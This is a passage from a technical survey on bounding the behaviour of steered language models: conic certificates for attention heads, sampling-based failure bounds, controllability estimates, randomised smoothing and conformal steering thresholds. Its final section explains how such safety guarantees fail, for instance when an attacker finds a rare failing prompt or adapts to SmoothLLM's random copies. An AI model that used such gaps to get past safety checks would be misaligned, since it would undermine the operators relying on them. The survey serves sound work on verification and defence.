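A simpler method bounds the weight and the value separately. The moving key's weight can reach 0.73 and its value can reach 3, so the bound is 2.19. No input attains this, because the weight is highest at u = 1 and the value at u = −1. If u can move only a tenth as far, the bound falls to 1.10 while the exact answer remains 1. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to the radius.

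The exact method also works when each token has a list of permitted versions, even when the query varies. If each of 20 tokens has five versions, there are about 95 trillion combinations. Ataei fixes each version of the query in turn and solves five separable problems.

### A relaxation with a quadratic gap

When the query varies within a ball or a box, Ataei bounds the worst case with a *relaxation*, an easier problem whose maximum is at least as large as the true one. The relaxation replaces each product of two unknowns, such as a perturbation times an attention weight, with a new unknown. It arranges these unknowns in a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues, a condition that any matrix of the actual products satisfies. In the example above, the output is 2a − au, where a is the weight of the moving key. The relaxation ties the unknown for au to both a and u, so it cannot combine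 the highest weight with the highest value as freely as the simpler method does.

For softmax, the relaxation uses the logarithm t of each attention weight a. It imposes a ≥ exp(t) exactly, through a convex set called the *exponential cone*, and bounds a from above by a chord of the exponential curve. If t varies over an interval of width w, the chord lies above the curve by at most w²/8 times the largest value of a on that interval. This is at most 0.5% of that value for w = 0.2 and 0.125% for w = 0.1.

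The other errors shrink in the same way, and for small radii ρ Ataei proves that

certificate − p* ≤ Kρ²

with a constant K that one can compute from the head. Halving the radius cuts the gap to about a quarter, while the movement of the output only halves, so the certificate becomes relatively more accurate. For some heads the gap really is proportional to ρ², so no better proof could give this relaxation a higher order of accuracy.

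The theory also explains why linear bound propagation is looser. Like a product of Lipschitz constants, it combines worst cases that rarely occur together for a single input. For example, if (x₁, x₂) lies in a disc of radius 1 around the origin, x₁² and x₂² can each reach 1, so bounding them separately gives a bound of 2 on their sum, which never exceeds 1. In GPT-2 small's layer normalisation, which has 768 entries, bounding the squares separately overestimates the quadratic part of the variance by a factor of 767. For a single layer of operations, searching for better slopes, as α-CROWN does, cannot remove this overestimate.

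Rounding can invalidate a certificate that is correct in theory. In a preliminary run, the optimisation software returned 230 bounds out of 60,154 that were below an output the head could actually produce. Ataei therefore uses the software's approximate solution to recompute each bound so that the bound is valid even if the solution is slightly wrong. Luna uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding.

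### Tests on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. Each normalised token vector that a head read, including the query, could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed fraction of the vector's length. The read-out c was the direction of the head's unperturbed output. For a position that attends to five tokens, the table gives the median gap as a percentage of the range over which the output can move.

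| Radius, share of token length | Conic certificate | α-CROWN | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 7.2% | 8.3% |
| 0.2% | 1.9% | 15.9% | 18.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 52.7% | 63.6% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 172% | 217% |

The conic certificate was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of four to twenty. With a varying query, the true worst case is unknown, so these gaps are measured against the worst input a search found. With the query fixed, Ataei could use exact worst cases, and the conic certificate's gap again grew almost exactly in proportion to the square of the radius. At a radius of 1%, the gap was 2.2%, compared with 11.3% for CROWN.

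The radii are small because GPT-2's attention is very sensitive to its normalised inputs. At a radius of 1%, the upper and lower limits on at least one attention weight typically differed by a factor of about 14, and at 2% by a factor of nearly 190. In a test with one prompt, branching on the scores reduced the median gap at a 1% radius from 8.7% to 2.0%.

The extra accuracy requires much more computing time. A conic certificate with a varying query took a median of 22 seconds for five tokens and 382 seconds for 13, while CROWN took about 0.02 seconds for five. At the 13-token rate, certifying all 144 heads for one prompt would take about 15 hours. Ataei proposes a version whose size grows only linearly with the number of tokens, but has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

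These results come from one recent paper by a single author. The code and the exact fixed-query worst cases are public, so others can check them.

### Using a certificate for an intervention

These experiments perturb words, pixels or normalised tokens, but the same methods apply to steering if the perturbation set describes what is uncertain about the intervention. An operator with one prompt and one known vector does not need a certificate, because they can run the steered model. A certificate is useful when the strength is not yet fixed, when someone may recompute the vector from other examples, or when the activation may vary.

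As with a Lipschitz bound, the relevant quantity is the logit margin, the score of the desired next token minus the score of a rival. If the margin is 3 at the centre of the set, a proof that it can fall by at most 2.4 guarantees that the desired token outscores the rival throughout the set, whereas a bound of 4 leaves open whether it does.

A ball centred on the unsteered activation would give a poor bound if it had to contain the steered activation as well. Even a perpendicular steering vector a tenth as long as the activation moves the normalised activation by five times the largest radius at which Ataei reports conic certificates. The operator can instead run the steered model and centre the ball on the steered activation, so that the ball has to cover only the uncertainty about the vector.

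That uncertainty can be small enough. If activation differences typically lie a distance of 10 from their mean, the average over 100 independent pairs has a typical error of about 1. For an activation of length 100, this is a radius of roughly 1% after normalisation. At that radius, the conic certificate's median gap was 9.8% of the output's range, while CROWN's was more than twice the range. The certificate covers every vector in the ball, but a newly estimated vector may fall outside the ball because of sampling error.

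An unknown strength is easier to handle than an unknown direction. The states h + αv form a line segment, so the operator can cut it into ten parts and bound each one separately. Errors that grow with the square of the width then fall by a factor of about 100. This approach is infeasible for a ball in 768 dimensions, because halving every coordinate would produce 2⁷⁶⁸ parts.

When the operator steers every token position, they add the same vector to each, but Ataei's sets let each token move independently. The bound remains valid, but it also covers cases this intervention never produces, such as neighbouring tokens moving in opposite directions. If the operator steers only earlier tokens, the last token's query is fixed at the next attention layer, so the exact method applies there. In later layers the query varies too, because the last token has already attended to the steered ones.

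### From one head to generated text

A block adds the outputs of many heads. Summing their separate worst cases gives a valid bound, but it can be very loose. If one head contributes u and another contributes −u, with u between −1 and 1, the separate maxima add up to 2, although the true sum is always zero.

The verifier must then enclose the block's possible outputs in a new set for the next block. Ataei tested this step on a single GPT-2 block by perturbing one input token. The test bounded the part of the block's response that a linear approximation misses, as an attention head in the next block would read it. The theory predicted that bounding operations separately would overestimate this part by a median factor of 140. At the two smaller radii tested, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times the size predicted for each case. The test covered only one block and perturbations of at most 0.2%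 of the token's length. No conic method exists yet for several blocks, and multiplying a bound for each layer brings back the enormous products of Lipschitz constants. Randomised smoothing avoids the layer-by-layer calculation but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

Even a tight bound for the whole network would cover only one forward pass. To guarantee the next token when the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the verifier has to prove a positive margin over each of about 50,000 alternatives. The following pass then starts from a set of possible keys and values at the steered positions, because the certificate fixes the chosen token but not the activations behind it. If the bounds cannot exclude a second candidate, the verifier has to follow both continuations, and two possible tokens at each of 20 steps produce more than a million possible texts. Random sampling makes this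 worse, because a lower-scoring token can still be chosen even when the margin is positive.

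## Statistical guarantees that treat the network as a black box

An operator can bound the steered model's failure rate by running it many times and counting how often the finished text fails, without bounding every possible continuation. The bound uses no information about the layers, so their nonlinearity cannot invalidate it. Unlike a worst-case certificate, which covers every input in a set, it allows for some failures.

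### Counting failures

If each trial fails independently with probability q, then n trials all succeed with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This is below 5% whenever q exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so after n successes and no failures, the operator can say with 95% confidence that q is at most this bound. For n = 1,000, the bound is 0.30%. The Clopper–Pearson method extends the calculation to any number of failures, and one failure in 1,000 trials raises the bound to 0.47%.

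The meaning of q depends on what varies between trials. *Lumos* (2025) draws prompts independently from a stated distribution, so q is the failure rate for a new prompt from that distribution. A bound from 1,000 medical questions therefore does not apply to requests for code. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues keep the prompt fixed, so q reflects only the random choice of tokens in the answer.

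A failure rate of 0.3% may be far too high. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) considers a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one out-of-domain answer per year. This requires a failure probability of around 10⁻⁹, and demonstrating that would take about three billion trials without a failure. At the same traffic, a rate of 0.3% allows about 2,600 failures a day.

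Sampling also gives no useful lower bound when failures are rare, because zero observed failures are compatible with q = 0. Nazeri and colleagues obtain a lower bound by searching the tree of possible answers. The probability of an answer's opening is the product of its token probabilities, and once an opening is harmful, they count every continuation as harmful. If the search finds two harmful openings with probabilities 0.0002 and 0.00005, and neither extends the other, then q is at least 0.00025, with no sampling error. They find such openings by steering generation with a difference-of-means vector for harmfulness. A poor vector makes the search find fewer harmful openings, but the bound remains valid because the probabilities come from the original model.

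### GenCtrl and the controllability of generative models

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use sampling to estimate which outputs a user can obtain. They treat a conversation as a control system in which each turn is a time step. The conversation starts from an initial prompt, the user's later messages are the control inputs, and a readout function measures each response, for example by counting its characters. The *reachable set* from an initial prompt contains every measured value that some sequence of inputs can produce by a given turn. The model is *controllable* on a set of values if the user can reach all of them from every initial prompt.

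A language model can produce only finitely many texts of a given length, so even a continuous score such as formality takes discrete values. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide the score's range into N bins of width γ and ignore any bin that a randomly drawn input reaches with probability below a chosen threshold p.

The algorithm draws random inputs, runs the conversation, records the measured value and repeats this m times. The estimated reachable set contains everything within γ of a recorded value. If

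m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

then with confidence 1 − δ the estimate contains every bin whose probability is at least p. The proof is short. All m samples miss a given bin of this kind with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the probability of missing any of the N bins is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ, and the formula makes this at most δ. The theorem requires independent samples and a bounded measurement, but no linearity, Lipschitz constant or access to the weights.

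With ten bins and p = δ = 0.05, the formula requires 104 conversations, though about 40 were enough in a test on Gemma3-4B. Rarer outputs need many more samples. For a toxicity example with eight bins, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, Cheng and colleagues state a sample size of 2,204, but their formula gives 5,073. The smaller number matches a calculation that mixes base-10 and natural logarithms, and it guarantees only about 12% confidence.

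"Unreachable" here means that the chosen distribution of inputs rarely produces the value. If one random input in 200 leads to toxic text, 104 samples will miss it about 59% of the time, even though a carefully written prompt might produce it every time.

To estimate controllability, the algorithm repeats the procedure for k random initial prompts and keeps only the values it found from all of them. The aim is to find the values that at least a share 1 − α of initial prompts can reach. A second theorem bounds the weight of wrongly included values by ε, with an error probability δ_C in addition to the errors in the reachable sets, if

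k ≥ log(εδ_C) / log(1 − α)

In the experiments, α is 0.1, and ε and the total error probability are both 0.05. For ten bins, 62 initial prompts with 201 conversations each would satisfy both formulas.

This second guarantee is weaker than it appears. Its proof assumes that the estimated reachable sets contain only bins with probability at least p, but the first theorem does not exclude rarer ones. Suppose 80% of initial prompts reach a value with a probability of at least 5%, and the rest with a probability of 4%. That is less than the required 90% of prompts, but with these sample sizes the estimate would almost always include the value.

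Cheng and colleagues also state that the estimate never omits a value that belongs in the target set. However, a value that 95% of prompts can reach and the others never reach would remain in the estimate after all 62 comparisons only about 4% of the time. The estimate is therefore best understood as the values the algorithm found from every sampled prompt.

### How far prompting controlled the outputs

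The experiments tested three small language models in five-turn conversations. After each wrong answer, the user told the model what it had produced and what the request had been. The table shows what share of the requested range was in the estimated controllable set when the first message also contained five examples.

| Requested property | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | incomplete | all | all |
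| Text length, 1 to 10 characters | below 80% | below 80% | 80% |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An odd or an even number | incomplete | all | incomplete |

Without examples, none of the three models covered the whole formality range. Success at one task did not predict success at another. Gemma, for example, covered every level of formality but not both odd and even numbers. Feedback did not reliably bring answers closer to the target, and formality often overshot. Larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for random answers.

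A model can produce every value of an output property without letting the user choose which one. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. A user who needs a specific value must therefore also measure how closely outputs follow requests.

The framework allows steering vectors as inputs, but Cheng and colleagues tested only prompts. Their results need not carry over to steering, because *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely moves activations to states that no prompt produces, ignoring the effects of storing numbers with fewer bits. An operator could apply the algorithm to steering by drawing a vector's strength at random from a fixed range. The estimate would hold only for that vector, range, readout and distribution of initial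 prompts. A separate estimate for each vector seems necessary, since *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* reports that effectiveness varies markedly between concepts.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns sampling into a guarantee for every small change to an input. Let f be a classifier that labels an input safe or unsafe. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input and returns the label that f gives most often. If that label has probability p > 1/2, then *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that g returns the same label for every input closer than

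R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. This formula for R is the one-sided form of a general theorem that also uses the probability of the second most common label. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) derives the one-sided form by replacing that probability with its upper limit, 1 − p.

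Of all classifiers with the same p, including nonlinear ones, a classifier with a flat boundary can lower the label's probability fastest as the input moves. Moving the input a distance d straight towards this boundary lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers it from 0.9 to 0.75, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to one half.

In practice, one estimates p by sampling and uses a lower confidence limit. If 1,000 noisy samples all receive the same label, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and R is 1.37 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 such samples, R rises only to 2.0. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), certificates need tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input, which is impractical for large models.

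The certificate applies only to g, the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, so the operator has to deploy g to benefit from the guarantee. Suppose f labels every number safe except those between 0.10 and 0.11. With σ = 0.5, f labels noisy copies of 0 safe about 99.2% of the time, so the certified radius around 0 is about 1.2. But f itself gives a different label at 0.105, which is within that radius.

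The theorem applies wherever one adds the noise. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) adds it to the latent space of a generator, and one could also add it to a transformer's residual stream. The certificate would then cover every vector shorter than R added at that point. But covering a vector of length 10 with p = 0.9 requires σ = 7.8. In 768 dimensions, such noise typically has length 216, which is more than twice as long as an activation of length 100.

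Adding random noise to a network's activations may change its output less than the length of the noise vector suggests. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) found that GPT-2 XL was somewhat resistant to random vectors as long as a steering vector, although random vectors ten times as long noticeably changed its output. As with rounding errors, this resistance reveals little about how the network responds to a vector in a chosen direction, because in 1,600 dimensions a random vector of length 10 typically has a component of only 0.25 along any given steering vector.

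Most applications to language models add noise to the text or near the input. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) defends against adversarial prompts by adding noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) smooths a GPT-4o detector of harmful requests by randomly replacing tokens. Its detections provably withstand changes to 2.02 tokens on average.

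Random rewording that preserves a prompt's meaning can shift the average output of a module inside the network. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) corrects this shift without retraining, which increased the share of examples that could be certified. This is evidence that correcting a network's internal outputs can improve a statistical guarantee, but only a guarantee against random rewording.

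### Conformal thresholds for steering

Conformal methods use past cases to set a threshold for a decision, such as whether to steer. They assume *exchangeability*, which means the past cases and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) applies the idea to a robot-control model steered with language. A learned score predicts how much steering will help. Given 99 past cases in which steering did harm, for example, the method takes the 95th smallest of their scores as the threshold and permits steering only above it. The score of a new harmful case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so the method permits steering in at most 5% of such cases.

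The 5% limit applies to the share of harmful cases that the rule permits, so the share of permitted interventions that are harmful can be much higher. If steering would do harm in 900 of 1,000 cases, the rule may permit 45 of them. If it also permits 20 of the 100 helpful cases, 45 of the 65 permitted interventions, or 69%, are harmful.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) bounds the opposite error, unnecessary intervention in safe text. A value function scores the unfinished text, and the method intervenes if any score falls below a threshold. With 99 safe calibration texts and a 5% limit on unnecessary interventions, the threshold may trigger an intervention in at most four of those texts. The theorem does not bound how much harmful text passes without intervention.

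*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) explains that conformal validity does not depend on the quality of the score. A poor score only makes the rule less useful, for example by blocking most helpful steering. The score could come from the features in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), which are taken from hidden states early in generation. On unseen concepts, these features predict whether steering will work, with a macro-F1 of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

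Choosing the strength of a steering vector is harder because standard conformal risk control assumes that the loss only rises or only falls as the threshold changes. For example, *CORA* (2026) limits harmful actions by agents that operate phone apps by choosing the largest threshold for which (harmful cases + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the permitted rate. The added 1 allows for the new case being harmful. A complete proof compares this threshold with the larger one that the operator would choose if the new case's loss were known, so it works only if raising the threshold never reduces the loss.

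Steering strength often breaks this rule. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), suppressing an overconfidence direction made models' stated confidence more accurate up to a moderate strength. Beyond that, the benefit levelled off or declined in most settings. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to losses that rise and fall.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. Applied to steering, its rule would cap each response's probability before rescaling at β times its probability in the unsteered model. With β = 2, steering could raise a response's probability from 1% to at most 2% before rescaling. The method chooses β from calibration data to keep the risk below a target.

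### How the premises can fail

Worst-case bounds depend on a correct model of the network and a set that contains the actual input, whereas statistical bounds depend on how the operator collected the test cases and judged the results.

The 1,000 trials are not independent if they consist of ten prompts with 100 answers each and the prompt alone determines whether an answer fails. The operator then has only ten independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 26%. Successive decisions in a conversation raise a similar problem. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) notes for robot control that each input depends on earlier steering decisions, so the inputs are not independent draws. One remedy is to count each complete conversation as one trial.

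The prompt distribution can also change after the test. Suppose a steered model never fails on English prompts but fails on 20% of Spanish ones. If 5% of users write in Spanish, the overall failure rate is 1%, more than three times the bound from an English test. The system must stay fixed too. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) requires a new certificate if a change to the weights, decoding method, system prompt or prompt distribution alters the certified distribution. Switching on a steering vector also changes the answers, so a bound from testing the unsteered model does not apply to the steered one.

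Testing several settings and keeping the best makes the bound too optimistic. Suppose an operator tests 20 steering strengths on 1,000 fresh prompts each, and every strength has a true failure rate of 0.3%. Each strength has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, so there is a 64% chance that at least one shows none. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) corrects for this selection by dividing the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. With 20 strengths, the correction raises the bound on the failure rate after 1,000 successes from 0.30% to 0.60%.

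The judge's accuracy in detecting failures matters as much as the sample size. If a judge detects only one in ten real failures, a bound of 0.3% on detected failures means the real rate could be as high as 3%. A controller's own probe is an even worse judge. LiSeCo's formula guarantees that the probe's score stays within the limit at the controlled layer, so this test would show no failures even if the text were toxic.

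The failure rate in a random test does not measure the risk from an adversary who chooses inputs after the test. Suppose one prompt in a million makes the steered model fail. A test with 1,000 random prompts has a 0.1% chance of including such a prompt, but an attacker who finds one can submit it every time. A smoothing guarantee covers every change within its radius, including one that an attacker chooses, but a specific defence may need further assumptions. SmoothLLM, for example, answers several randomly altered copies of each prompt. Its certificate in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes that the attacker cannot see the random seeds or adapt the attack to those copies.
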